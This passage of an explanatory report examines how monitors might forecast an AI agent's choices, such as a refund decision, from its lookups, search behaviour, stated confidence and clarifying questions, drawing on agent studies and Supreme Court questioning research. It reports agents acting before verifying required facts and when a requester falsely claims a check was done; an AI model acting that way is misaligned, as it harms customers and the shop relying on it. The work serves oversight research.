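| Order | It reads the fault policy before the customer's history | The fault may weigh more in the decision |
| Repetition | It looks up the same order three times | It is stuck and may hand over to a human |
| Omission | It has not checked when the fault appeared | It may decide on the delivery date alone |

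Suppose the shop continues the kettle request 100 times from just after the order lookup, and 62 runs end in a denial, as before. The agent opens a file with details of the four earlier refunds in 60 runs, and 48 of these end in a denial. It never opens the file in the other 40, and 14 of those end in a denial. Seeing the agent open the file therefore raises the forecast from 62% to 80%. If the monitor scores each run only by whether the agent opened the file, its AUROC is 0.73. All the runs concern the same request, so differences between requests can't explain the result.

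Omissions are harder to use during a run, because an agent that has not opened the file may still do so. The 35% denial rate applies to runs that never open it, so a monitor can use that rate as a forecast only when the agent is about to act.

The agent might open the file because it already leans towards a denial, or reading the file might lead it to one. Either way, opening the file predicts a denial. But if the shop later adds the file to every order record, the agent will have no reason to open it separately, and the signal will disappear.

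### How starting points shape the search and the answer

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested how an agent's starting conditions affect its searches and answers. They built 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a question and 19 to 29 short documents, and gave ten models tools to search for and open the documents. Because the facts were invented, the models could not answer from memory.

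In one test, the first page of results contained a document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and a neutral one. Only the order of the first two varied. In nine of the ten models, agents adopted the wrong answer 7.6 to 66 percentage points more often when the document supporting it came first. The result for the tenth model, Fable 5, was unclear because some responses were missing. When the researchers instead put all the evidence into the prompt, order had a detectable effect in only one model. Agents also didn't have to open documents in that version, so the comparison reflects the whole search process and not just order.

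Xiao and Yu did not build a forecaster, but their counts show how well one could do by checking whether the agent had opened the document with the right answer. These figures cover runs where the wrong document came first, and the last column follows from the counts:

| Model | Adopted wrong answer after opening the right document | Adopted wrong answer without opening it | AUROC of "did not open it" |
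|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 22% of 159 runs | 100% of 41 runs | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% of 58 runs | 43% of 142 runs | 0.71 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66% of 181 runs | 100% of 19 runs | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% of 193 runs | 29% of 7 runs | 0.47 |

The same signal is useful for the first two models but nearly useless for the others. MiniMax and GPT-5.6 Sol usually opened the right document but still adopted the wrong answer. A shop that changed the model behind its agent would have to recheck which lookups predict a denial. The search results also showed a few words of each document, so an agent might have seen a document's main claim without opening it.

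#### A hypothesis from the user

In another test, the user named a wrong answer and added, "I'm not sure — can you check?" Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 percentage points in six models and did not detectably change in three Claude models. The six models' searches show that they went wrong at different stages.

GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved evidence against the user's suggestion 55.5 percentage points less often, and its searches tended to repeat the name the user gave. Qwen3-Next still retrieved such evidence in most runs but opened it 32.5 points less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 retrieved and opened it about as often as before, yet its accuracy fell by 15.2 points. A monitor could notice Luna's mistake from the wording of its queries and Qwen's from the documents it didn't open, but Haiku's search log would show little sign of its mistake.

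An agent that repeats the user's suggestion in its queries may not prefer it. The search tool matched keywords, so any query containing the suggested name would return more documents about that name. An agent that sincerely wanted to test the suggestion could produce the same log.

Opening more evidence was not a reliable sign of a better answer either. When Xiao and Yu told agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, MiniMax opened such evidence 7.0 points more often and became 10.5 points less accurate. GLM-5 became 30.1 points more accurate with almost no change in what it opened.

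### Acting before the investigation is complete

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, found that agents often act while an important fact is still missing. They tested ten combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, on 656 cases. In one example, before refunding a duplicate charge, the agent has to confirm that this particular charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and what the amount is. Reading the record of a different charge does not count, even if the amounts match.

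In cases that called for a single action, the agent acted before establishing the required facts in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs where it acted. When it acted after establishing them, it succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations. In cases where the agent should have investigated and then done nothing, it stopped before finishing the investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of runs. An incomplete investigation can therefore come before either an action or a decision not to act, so a monitor can't use it to predict which will follow.

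Lin and colleagues then made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 cases and ran three of the combinations on them. The agents acted much less often than when they had the record, but they still acted in 66 of 129 runs. In 65 of those 66, the agent called the tool that should have returned the missing record, but the researchers did not establish whether it did so before acting.

At the shop, a monitor that checks only whether the agent called the order tool would miss this problem, so it has to read what the tool returned. If the order record has no delivery date, these results suggest that a refund is still quite possible.

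A claim by the requester that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory had a larger effect than the missing record. The three combinations acted in 6, 10 and 6 of 43 cases with the claim, compared with 23, 20 and 23 without it. Adding irrelevant records led agents to make about one more lookup call per run but didn't clearly change how often they acted, so a longer search is weak evidence that an agent will hold back.

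### Predicting failure from the first search

Most forecasting work on tool use predicts whether the agent will succeed. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) predicts this from the first search alone. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered questions that required combining facts from several pages. The search tool sometimes returned the right pages and sometimes misleading ones.

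The researchers trained a simple classifier on features of the first step, such as query length, the number of hedging words and how many words the query shared with the title of the returned page. On new questions, it predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.796 for Qwen and 0.849 for Llama. Failure was less common when the query and title shared more words, and more common when the query was longer or contained more hedging. An agent that sounded doubtful therefore did not necessarily treat the evidence with more caution.

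Part of this accuracy probably comes from recognising bad search results. When the tool returns an unrelated page, the page's title shares few words with the query, and the agent is likely to fail whatever it does next. The AUROC fell to 0.751 and 0.763 when the researchers removed the most obviously unrelated results and kept misleading pages on the same topic.

The clearest limit appeared on runs where the tool misled the agent once and then worked properly. The classifier for Qwen scored 0.516 on these runs, barely better than guessing. The first step still looked bad, but many agents recovered once they received good evidence. In the refund run, an order lookup that returns the wrong customer's record would be a strong warning if every later lookup did the same, but a weak one if the agent's next call returned the right record.

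### Confidence during a long search

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through much longer searches. Five open models answered difficult research questions from three benchmarks, using tools to search the web and read pages. At each step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100 ("verbal confidence"). The researchers also calculated several measures of uncertainty from the model's token probabilities.

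Halfway through the runs, no measure predicted failure with an average AUROC above 0.60 across the 15 model-benchmark pairs. At 90% of the way, all were still below 0.70. The AUROC for verbal confidence then jumped to 0.85 at the last step. Combining the measures did not improve prediction earlier in the run. Prediction was somewhat better than average for Kimi K2.6, with an AUROC of 0.671 at the midpoint.

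The prompt may explain some of the weakness, because Li and colleagues asked how likely the current step was to find relevant information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. But they also asked one model for the chance that its current path would lead to the correct answer, and its forecasts improved just as late.

#### Changes of direction

Their main explanation is that agents keep changing direction. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, then for both together. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 over four steps. The combined search led to the right person, and confidence rose to 95. At the fourth step, a monitor would have seen falling confidence in a run that was about to succeed.

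On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, 86.8% of runs contained at least one phrase such as "let me try a different approach", and the average run had 8.5. To check whether question difficulty explained the whole effect, Li and colleagues grouped one model's runs by how often it solved each question. Within these groups, confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.57 just before the last change of direction and 0.74 to 0.82 five steps after it. However, the last change can't be identified during live monitoring.

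Confidence was more informative in programming tasks. For three models working in a command line, its AUROC at the midpoint was between 0.655 and 0.781. These agents changed direction less often, and their actions had lasting effects. An agent can abandon a web search without undoing anything, but it may have to reverse a change to a file. These differences could explain why confidence was more informative, although the two kinds of task differ in other ways too.

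#### Repeated failed searches

What the agent did was a better early signal than what it said about its confidence. Li and colleagues had a second model read the runs of GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp and judge the risk of failure from patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches. These are the AUROCs for predicting failure:

| Share of run completed | Agent's stated confidence | Repeated failed searches |
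|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.622 |
| 50% | 0.560 | 0.680 |
| 90% | 0.701 | 0.767 |
| 100% | 0.933 | 0.806 |

The test covered one agent and one benchmark. Harder questions produce more failed searches, so the second model may have partly measured question difficulty.

### Gradual departures from the usual path

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) controlled for task difficulty by comparing runs of the same task by the same model. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and programming tasks three times. For 515 model-task pairs, some attempts succeeded and others failed.

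For each task, Lee identified the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's adherence is the overlap between the tools it used and this usual set, measured in the same way as the earlier overlap between the tools a model used and those a task required.

Suppose successful refund agents usually use four tools, for orders, payments, policies and refunds. Another agent uses the order, policy and refund tools plus a warranty search. Three of the five tools in either set are in both, so the agent's adherence is 0.6.

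Successful runs had higher adherence than failed ones by 0.060 on average, but the difference appeared late. Lee also calculated it at several points during the runs:

| Share of run completed | Successful minus failed adherence |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | +0.011 |
| 50% | +0.012 |
| 75% | +0.015 |
| 100% | +0.039 |

The differences up to the halfway point were too small to distinguish from zero. The first tool call did not predict the outcome either. Runs that began with a tool that was less common for that model and task succeeded 51.3% of the time.

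Calls to tools outside the usual set tended to follow one another. After one such call, the chance that the next would also be unusual rose by 22.7 percentage points, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. The increase was slightly smaller in successful runs.

Xiao and Yu found a related effect when they gave agents a history of ten searches that led nowhere and counted how often the agents switched to a more productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with a neutral history of the same length and 23.5% with the dead-end history. In seven other models, the dead-end history reduced switching by only 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points compared with the neutral history, and in MiniMax it had no effect. Earlier searches can thus keep an agent from changing direction, but how strongly depends on the model.

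The data don't establish Lee's conclusion that departing from the usual path causes failure. A misunderstanding early in a run could lead the agent both to use unusual tools and to fail, without the tools causing the failure. Some of the difference at the end may also come from the measure itself, since an agent that gives up before sending the required email won't have called the email tool.

Lee estimates that restarting the least adherent third of runs at the 75% mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. No one has tested this, and Lee assumes that the new runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful ones do. Adherence is also of limited use for forecasting a choice, because an agent that wrongly denies a refund may use the same tools as one that correctly grants it until the last call.

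### Errors already in the log

A monitor can do better if it only has to recognise that an error has occurred. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, examined 2,183 runs by agents that operate websites. For each failed run, they used another model to find the first serious error that the agent never corrected. They then trained a classifier to tell whether a run had passed that point, using 31 features of the visible log, such as repeated actions, loops and error messages.

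These features gave AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.85 across five models and two benchmarks. A method that used token probabilities scored 0.63 to 0.86 on the four models that provided them. For signals like these, the shop would lose little by renting a model that returns only text.

One agent had to set a due date in January 2030. At step 8 it clicked "Previous Month" when it should have opened the list of years, and it repeated the click at step 9. The estimated risk first rose above one half at step 8. The run continued to its limit of 30 steps, so stopping it at the alarm would have avoided most of the steps, although the alarm came only after the mistake.

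Labelling steps as failures only from the first uncorrected error onward also reduced false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier trained on final outcomes would have stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs, while one trained on the new labels would have stopped about 28%. Some of that reduction is automatic, because the new labels mark fewer steps as failures and so lower the predicted risk everywhere. When Pan and colleagues chose thresholds that stopped at most 20% of successful runs, their best classifiers caught about 44% of failures after the error but before the run ended.

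In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, Grotov and Malykh (2026) forecast only the next step. They used a small model to measure how surprising each token of a coding agent's output was. The surprise of a token y is −ln q(y), where q(y) is the probability the small model gave it. A probability of 0.5 gives a surprise of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

A classifier that used this and two related measures predicted whether the agent's next piece of code would run without an error. On one standard benchmark, its AUROC was about 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence. The classifier worked best when the researchers measured the reasoning and the code separately, because ordinary variation in the reasoning hid small irregularities in the code.

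The forecast comes only one action ahead, but that is early enough to block the action. When Grotov and Malykh made the agent reconsider code that looked likely to fail, errors fell from 21% to 15% of calls, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 49% to 44%.

### From forecasting success to forecasting a choice

Forecasts of failure scored around 0.80 after one step in Zhang and colleagues' study, but below 0.60 halfway through a run in Li and colleagues'. The gap is probably due to how easily the agents could recover. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a search tool that returned misleading pages at first usually kept returning them, so the first result was a good predictor of the rest of the run. When the tool began to work properly, the first result no longer predicted failure. In Li and colleagues' study, agents could drop a bad line of search and start another.

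Lee's comparison suggests the same thing, since good and bad runs of the same task by the same model looked almost alike until late. This is consistent with the low within-task AUROCs that other researchers found early in programming runs. An early warning is more credible when the log contains something hard to undo, such as an edited file or a tool that keeps failing.

Very little of this work forecasts which action an agent will choose. Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Lee and Pan and colleagues predict or explain success, and Grotov and Malykh predict whether code will run. Xiao and Yu and Lin and colleagues recorded what the agents answered or did but did not train a forecaster on the earlier searches. Some of the probes described earlier forecast whether a model will choose to call a tool, but they need the model's activations.

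A forecast of failure is a poor substitute, because it doesn't separate undeserved refunds, which the shop could hold, from unfair denials.

Lookups might forecast the refund agent's choice better than they forecast its success, since the agent may change its line of search several times while still leaning toward the same refund decision. Running the same request repeatedly would show whether lookups forecast the choice better, and whether the signal appears before the agent writes its decision.

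## Forecasting from questions asked before deciding

A monitor can see the questions an agent asks the user before acting, even if it can't read the agent's reasoning or tool calls. The best evidence that questions can predict decisions comes from the US Supreme Court, where researchers have compared thousands of hearings with the decisions that followed. Justices tend to ask more questions of the side they go on to reject. An agent, however, usually asks because it lacks a fact, and the reply can push its decision either way.

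### Counting questions in the Supreme Court

The petitioner in a Supreme Court case lost in a lower court and wants that decision reversed, while the respondent wants it upheld. Lawyers for each side usually have half an hour to speak, and the justices interrupt them with questions. The justices have already read both sides' written arguments, and they vote in private soon after the hearing.

Before he became chief justice, John Roberts counted the questions in 28 cases. In 24 of them (86%), the side that received more questions lost. *Inquiring Minds Want to Know* (Johnson, Black and colleagues, 2009) describes two other small studies. Sarah Shullman scored the questions in ten cases from 1 (most helpful) to 5 (most hostile) and found that losing sides received more questions and more hostile ones. Lawrence Wrightsman examined 24 cases and concluded that simple counts were unreliable unless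 combined with the number of hostile questions.

Johnson and colleagues then tested the idea on 2,086 cases argued between the Court's 1979 and 1995 terms. They counted everything a justice said as a question, including remarks unrelated to the case. For each extra question the petitioner received relative to the respondent, the petitioner's odds of winning were about 2% lower. The petitioner's estimated chance of winning was 64% when both sides received the same number of questions and 39% when the petitioner received 50 more.

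Johnson and colleagues' model classified 66.2% of cases correctly using the number of questions, and 67.5% using the number of words. Always predicting a win for the petitioner would have been right about 60% of the time. The questions probably account for only part of this improvement, because the model also used the justices' ideology and the support each side had from the government and interest groups. Accuracy was also measured on the same cases used to fit the model, which tends to overstate how well a model predicts new cases.

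Epstein, Landes and Posner (2010), in *Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court*, extended the data to 2,952 cases from the 1979 to 2007 terms. Petitioners won 62% of them. These are the petitioner's win rates, depending on which side the justices questioned more:

| Side questioned more | By number of questions | By number of words |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent | 71% | 72% |
| Petitioner | 53% | 50% |

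The pattern remained when they adjusted for the subject of the case and for whether the federal government, which wins unusually often, was a party. But knowing only which side received more questions doesn't improve on the baseline of always predicting a win for the petitioner, because petitioners won slightly more than half of the cases in which they received more questions. Roberts's rule, which predicts that the side asked more questions will lose, would have been right in about 59% of the cases studied, less often than the baseline.

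The size of the imbalance is more useful, because only a large one would justify forecasting against the petitioner. If the respondent receives 56 questions, about the average, and the petitioner receives 81, the petitioner's estimated chance of winning is still 0.52. It falls to 0.33 if the petitioner receives 125.

The questions are also least informative in the closest cases. When all nine justices sided with the petitioner, the petitioner had received an average of 51 questions and the respondent 59. When the petitioner won by five votes to four, each side had received an average of 57.5.

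### Forecasting each justice's vote

Overall counts mix the questions of up to nine justices. Dickinson (2023), in *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court*, trained a separate model for each of 12 justices, using transcripts that identify the speaker. The data covered nearly 1,400 cases from 1998 to 2015. Dickinson left out Clarence Thomas, who hardly ever asked a question.

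The models used four kinds of information about a justice's questions to each side. The first row below covers how many questions the justice asked and how long they were, and the second covers how early the justice began and how many questions came in a row. Software scored the tone of each question from very negative to very positive. Dickinson also counted every word and every phrase of up to five words.

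| Information used | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Number and length of questions | 57.7% |
| Timing and runs of questions | 62.3% |
| Tone | 62.2% |
| Words and phrases | 64.4% |
| All four together | 73.2% |
| Baseline: always predict a vote for the petitioner | 60.7% |

Question counts alone did worse than the baseline, even though the average justice asked 7.7 questions of the side they voted against and 5.7 of the side they voted for. A difference in averages can be real but too small, compared with the variation between cases, to forecast individual votes.

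The 73.2% probably overstates what the questions reveal. Dickinson tested each model on a tenth of the data at a time and trained it on the rest, so a forecast for an early case could draw on later ones. The models' inputs also included which side was the petitioner. Some of the most predictive words were lawyers' names or topics such as "firearm" and "tribe", which carry information about the case but not about the justice's deliberation.

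A model that ignores the hearing can predict votes nearly as well. Dickinson cites work by Daniel Katz and colleagues that predicted 72% of votes from facts about the case, such as the legal issue and the lower court's decision. The two studies covered different periods, so the one-point gap is not a fair measure of what questions add.

#### Differences between justices

The models' accuracy varied widely between justices:

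| Justice | Questions to the side they voted for | Questions to the side they voted against | Accuracy, all information | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehnquist | 6.5 | 9.3 | 86.8% | 63.6% |
| O'Connor | 5.3 | 5.7 | 85.4% | 64.1% |
| Kennedy | 5.7 | 5.7 | 74.9% | 64.8% |
| Roberts | 9.4 | 11.5 | 59.8% | 63.5% |
| Sotomayor | 8.0 | 10.0 | 52.3% | 58.1% |

Kennedy and O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote, divided their questions almost evenly between the two sides, but the models predicting their votes still did well when given all the information. Roberts and Sotomayor clearly asked more questions of the side they rejected, yet their models did worse than the baseline. Dickinson attributes part of the variation to the amount of training data, but this can't explain the largest gap, between Rehnquist and Sotomayor, whose models were trained on similar numbers of cases (557 and 527).

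Most justices used a less friendly tone with the side they voted against or showed almost no difference, but Alito and Kagan were slightly friendlier to the side they voted against than to the side they voted for.

Requests for clarification predicted different votes depending on the justice. When Ginsburg asked "would you clarify one thing", it was a strong sign that she would vote against the side she was questioning. A similar phrase from Stevens was a good sign for that side, as was Kagan's "let me make sure I understand". With more than 15 million distinct phrases in the data, some of these patterns may be coincidences. The pattern for "well" at the start of a question is more convincing, because it was a bad sign from every justice in the study.

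### Why the losing side gets more questions

Epstein and colleagues discuss two theories of how judges behave. In the legalistic theory, judges try to apply the law neutrally. A lawyer with a weak case gets more questions because unsatisfactory answers lead to follow-ups. A justice who doubts one side after reading the written arguments may also question that side more to check whether its case is as weak as it seems.

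Under the realistic theory, justices often reach the hearing with a strong leaning and use their questions to persuade one another. They spend little time discussing a case before they vote, so the hearing is a chance to expose the weaknesses of the side they oppose. *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, a later book by the same three authors, adds that a judge who has cast even a tentative vote may fear losing face by changing it. Justices therefore have a reason to persuade their colleagues before the vote.

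The two theories are compatible, and Epstein and colleagues don't expect their data to rule out either. The difference matters to a forecaster because a justice who is trying to persuade colleagues has mostly decided, so the questions reveal the vote. But if the justice is testing a doubt, the lawyer's answers may still change the vote.

Justices are still undecided at the hearing in some cases. William Rehnquist, a former chief justice, wrote that hearings changed how he felt about a significant minority of cases, usually in areas of law he knew less well. A speaker in a roundtable published by Judicature (2022) similarly said that justices are still learning when a case is very close or involves an unfamiliar law. Their questions in these cases are most like those an agent asks when it lacks a fact.

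### What a missing fact is worth

The refund agent asks the customer when the fault appeared because the order record doesn't say. Unlike a judge on a panel, it has no colleagues to persuade or opposing lawyers to compare. An agent can also ask a question that argues a position, such as "Are you aware that our refund period ended four days ago?" A monitor could reasonably read that as a sign that the agent will deny the refund. But a question that only seeks information has to be interpreted by how much its answer could affect the decision.

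Suppose that a refund is right if the kettle failed in the first week and a denial is right if it failed yesterday. The agent puts the probability of a first-week fault at q. A wrong refund costs the shop $60, and a wrong denial costs $40 in lost business:

| Action | Fault in the first week | Fault yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $0 | $60 |
| Deny | $40 | $0 |

Granting the refund has an expected loss of 60(1 − q), and denying it has an expected loss of 40q. If the agent can't ask, it should choose whichever is smaller. If it knew when the fault appeared, it would always choose correctly and lose nothing. The expected value of perfect information is the loss that this knowledge would avoid:

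EVPI = the smaller of 60(1 − q) and 40q.

With q = 0.5, the expected losses are $30 for granting the refund and $20 for denying it, so the agent would deny it if it got no answer. Learning the answer is worth $20, so asking is rational if it costs less than that.

If a question costs $3 in delay and annoyance, the agent should ask whenever q is between 0.075 and 0.95. Because this range is so wide, the question reveals little about what the agent believes. It shows that the choice is still open and could depend on the date of the fault, but not which option the agent will choose.

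The answer may also be wrong. Suppose half of the customers whose kettles failed yesterday claim that the fault appeared in the first week. If q is 0.5, 75% of all customers will give the first-week answer, and a third of them will be lying. Each refund granted on that answer has an expected loss of $20, so the agent's expected loss across all customers is 0.75 × 20 = $15 per customer. The question now saves only $5, but it is still worth asking.

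#### How much the question improves the forecast

In the earlier example, 100 runs continued from just after the order lookup, and 62 of them ended in a denial. Suppose the agent asks about the fault in 60 of the 100 runs. The replies split evenly, as before, so 30 of those 60 runs end in a denial. In the other 40, the agent acts without asking and denies the refund 32 times.

| What the monitor knows | Probability of denial | Brier score |
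|---|---|---|
| Only the order lookup | 0.62 | 0.236 |
| Whether the agent asked | 0.50 if it asked, 0.80 if it didn't | 0.214 |
| The customer's reply as well | 0.10 or 0.90 after a reply, 0.80 without a question | 0.118 |

Knowing whether the agent asked a question slightly improves the monitor's average Brier score (lower is better), but most of that improvement comes from runs in which the agent didn't ask. When the agent does ask, the monitor becomes less certain. Seeing the reply improves the forecast more than knowing whether the agent asked.

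A monitor that sees the question can still prepare for the reply. It can infer that the decision will probably depend on the date of the fault, so the shop could check that date against a repair record or a photograph before the agent acts.

### When people ask and when they act

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) used the same calculation in *Act or Clarify?* to model when people ask for clarification. They call the quantity expected regret. In one experiment, 125 people read scenes such as a customer walking into a bar and asking what drinks it has. Participants could list every drink, list only one kind, such as soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted.

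In the model, listing everything always works but costs δ in effort, with a longer menu costing more. Listing only the kind the customer probably wants takes no extra effort but fails with probability ε, at a cost of 1. The expected regret of acting without asking is therefore the smaller of ε and δ. The probability of asking is

P(ask) = σ(τ(regret − c)),

where σ is the function used earlier for probes, c is the regret at which people ask half the time, and τ sets how sharply asking increases around that point. The fitted averages were τ = 3.6 and c = 0.18. Putting these and the other fitted averages into the formula gives:

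| Menu | Customer's preference | ε | δ | Regret | P(ask) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Unclear | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Long | Fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Short | Unclear | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Short | Fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The participants followed this pattern. With a long menu, they asked more often when the customer's preference was unclear. With a short menu, uncertainty made no detectable difference, because listing everything was easy. Versions of the model that ignored either uncertainty or effort fitted the participants' choices less well. The full model still missed some of their habits, such as their tendency to pick the kind of drink mentioned last in the scene.

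In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask for clarification or act at once after a request such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The kitchen had one, two or three cabinets. A little uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but more uncertainty didn't raise it further. The rating for acting at once fell by about 26 points with a little uncertainty and by about 8 more with further uncertainty. People were slightly more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

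A question from these participants would therefore have shown that they had some doubt, but not how much. The experiments measured people's choices and ratings in imagined scenes, so AI agents may ask questions for different reasons.

### Whether agents ask about facts that matter

Unless the agent tends to ask about things that matter, a monitor can't infer from its question that the date of the fault matters. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. In these tasks, an operator, which can be a person or another model, holds facts that are missing from the agent's records. The operator answers only questions about specific things, so the agent can't just ask whether there is anything else it should know.

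In one task, an agent plans rides for two vehicles. In its records, the first vehicle's return deadline is 11:40, but today the deadline is 10:00, which changes the best plan. The second vehicle has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. Tang and colleagues call this second kind of fact a twin.

They used optimisation software to calculate what each fact is worth. Instead of an average, they used the worst case:

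value = the minimum, over all plans, of the larger of two losses,

where one loss applies if the fact holds and the other if it doesn't. In the refund example, the worst case is $60 for granting and $40 for denying, so the fact is worth $40 on this measure, compared with $20 on the average measure at q = 0.5. Both measures are zero if the same action is best either way.

A fact's value also depends on what else the agent knows. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first vehicle's return time was worth 0.353 to an agent that knew only the records, but 0.007 to one that knew all the other missing facts. If the kettle had arrived 20 days ago, the shop would refund it regardless of when the fault appeared, so the date of the fault would be worth nothing.

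Three of the four models they tested asked regularly. They asked about facts that matter only a little more often than about twins:

| Model | Facts that matter | Twins | Chance that a fact it asks about matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39% | 27% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36% | 31% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36% | 29% | 55% |

The last column follows from the other two if the task contains equal numbers of twins and facts that matter. A monitor that had seen no questions would put the chance at 50%, so seeing a question adds little. On 17 larger tasks, the preference for facts that matter almost disappeared, and two of the three models asked about twins slightly more often. GPT-6.1 Sol showed almost no preference on this set even though it asked 11.2 questions per task, more than on any of the smaller sets.

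The fourth model, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked only 0.6 questions per task on average, and its first plan was unworkable in 98% of tasks. When Tang and colleagues gave it every missing fact at the start, its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.17, so it had needed facts that it didn't ask for. A lack of questions is therefore not reliable evidence that an agent's decision is easy.

These tasks involve large plans with many constraints. The refund agent has only a few facts to consider, so it may choose better questions. Results on the easiest tasks also suggest this, at least for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose average loss there was only 0.18 when it had to ask for the facts.

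#### Agents disagree about what is worth asking

Two questions can provide the same amount of information but differ greatly in value. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate is willing to relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Each question can resolve one yes-or-no uncertainty, but only the relocation question is likely to affect the hiring decision.

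De Lima and Yang gave 11 open models 142 short arguments and asked whether each was worth pursuing for each of 71 topics. For most pairs of models, the scores correlated at only 0.20 to 0.60. The models agreed when an argument clearly matched its topic, but often disagreed otherwise. The researchers didn't study the questions the models would write or any final decision. Still, the results suggest a monitor would have to learn separately for each model what its questions mean, much as Dickinson trained a separate model for each justice.

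#### The replies in a test have to be realistic

Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions and compared them with a language model given a simple prompt. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, the people left out the correcting fact in 43% of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. The language model left it out in 7% of its replies.

If the shop estimates the probability of a denial by resampling with a simulated customer that always answers completely and helpfully, it may overestimate the chance of a refund. Tang and colleagues reduced this problem by matching a simulated operator to the human replies. The simulated operator left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, close to the rate for people.

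### An experiment on agents' questions

None of these studies tried to forecast an agent's final action from the questions it asked. Tang and colleagues measured whether agents asked about useful facts and how good the agents' plans were, but not whether a question reveals what the agent is inclined to do.

The shop could test this by running each of several hundred refund requests many times and saving every run when the agent asks a question. It would then continue the run from each saved point with each of three fixed replies: the fault appeared in the first week, it appeared yesterday, or the customer doesn't remember. Fixing the reply would let the shop separate what the question indicates about the decision from the effect of the customer's answer.

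Suppose that, for the kettle, the agent asks a neutral question in 50 runs and mentions the expired refund period in another 50. The customer always answers that the fault appeared in the first week. The agent then denies the refund in 5 of the runs with a neutral question and 20 of the others. Of the 25 denials, 80% followed a question that mentioned the expired period, compared with 40% of the 75 refunds. A monitor that scored runs only by the type of question would have a within-task AUROC of

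0.5 + (0.80 − 0.40)/2 = 0.70.

In this case, the question would have revealed the agent's leaning, as a justice's question can. If the denial rate after the same reply were equal for both types of question, the within-task AUROC would be 0.5, and the wording would have no predictive value beyond the reply.

The agent might have shown the same leaning earlier, in its reasoning or its choice of files, so the shop should compare a forecaster that reads everything before the question with one that also reads the question. It should also include the runs where the agent asks nothing, since these may be the easiest to forecast.

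The shop could also test whether the wording affects the decision by replacing the question about the expired period with a neutral one, keeping everything before it unchanged, and letting the agent continue. If the agent still denied the refund more often, something earlier in the run would have caused the leaning. If the difference disappeared, writing the original question would have pushed the agent towards denial.

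### How clarifying questions affect users

People may read more into an agent's question than it justifies. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 180 people used a simulated AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half received recommendations straight away. Each person saw one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement.

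| | No questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Clarifying questions made people accept more of the assistant's recommendations, both correct and wrong. The gap in acceptance rates between correct and wrong recommendations hardly changed, at 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so people were about as good at telling the two apart either way.

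The effect was strongest for the topics the assistant had asked about. In one scenario, a user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it themselves, then recommended a lock that suited their answer but would take two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60% of recommendations when the mistake was on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They also identified the mistake less often in their follow-up requests (23% compared with 37%).

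Participants who answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better, and they saw less need to double-check its recommendations, but they didn't report significantly more trust in it. Because the recommendations also followed the preferences they had just given, the study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal recommendation.

A customer who has explained when the kettle failed might likewise accept a denial without noticing that the agent misread the delivery date. An employee reviewing the refund might also take the question about the fault as proof that the agent weighed the answer properly. Zheng and colleagues didn't test reviewers, but the shop could reduce this risk by having employees check the order and the policy before they read the conversation.

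## Why the signals stop matching the decision

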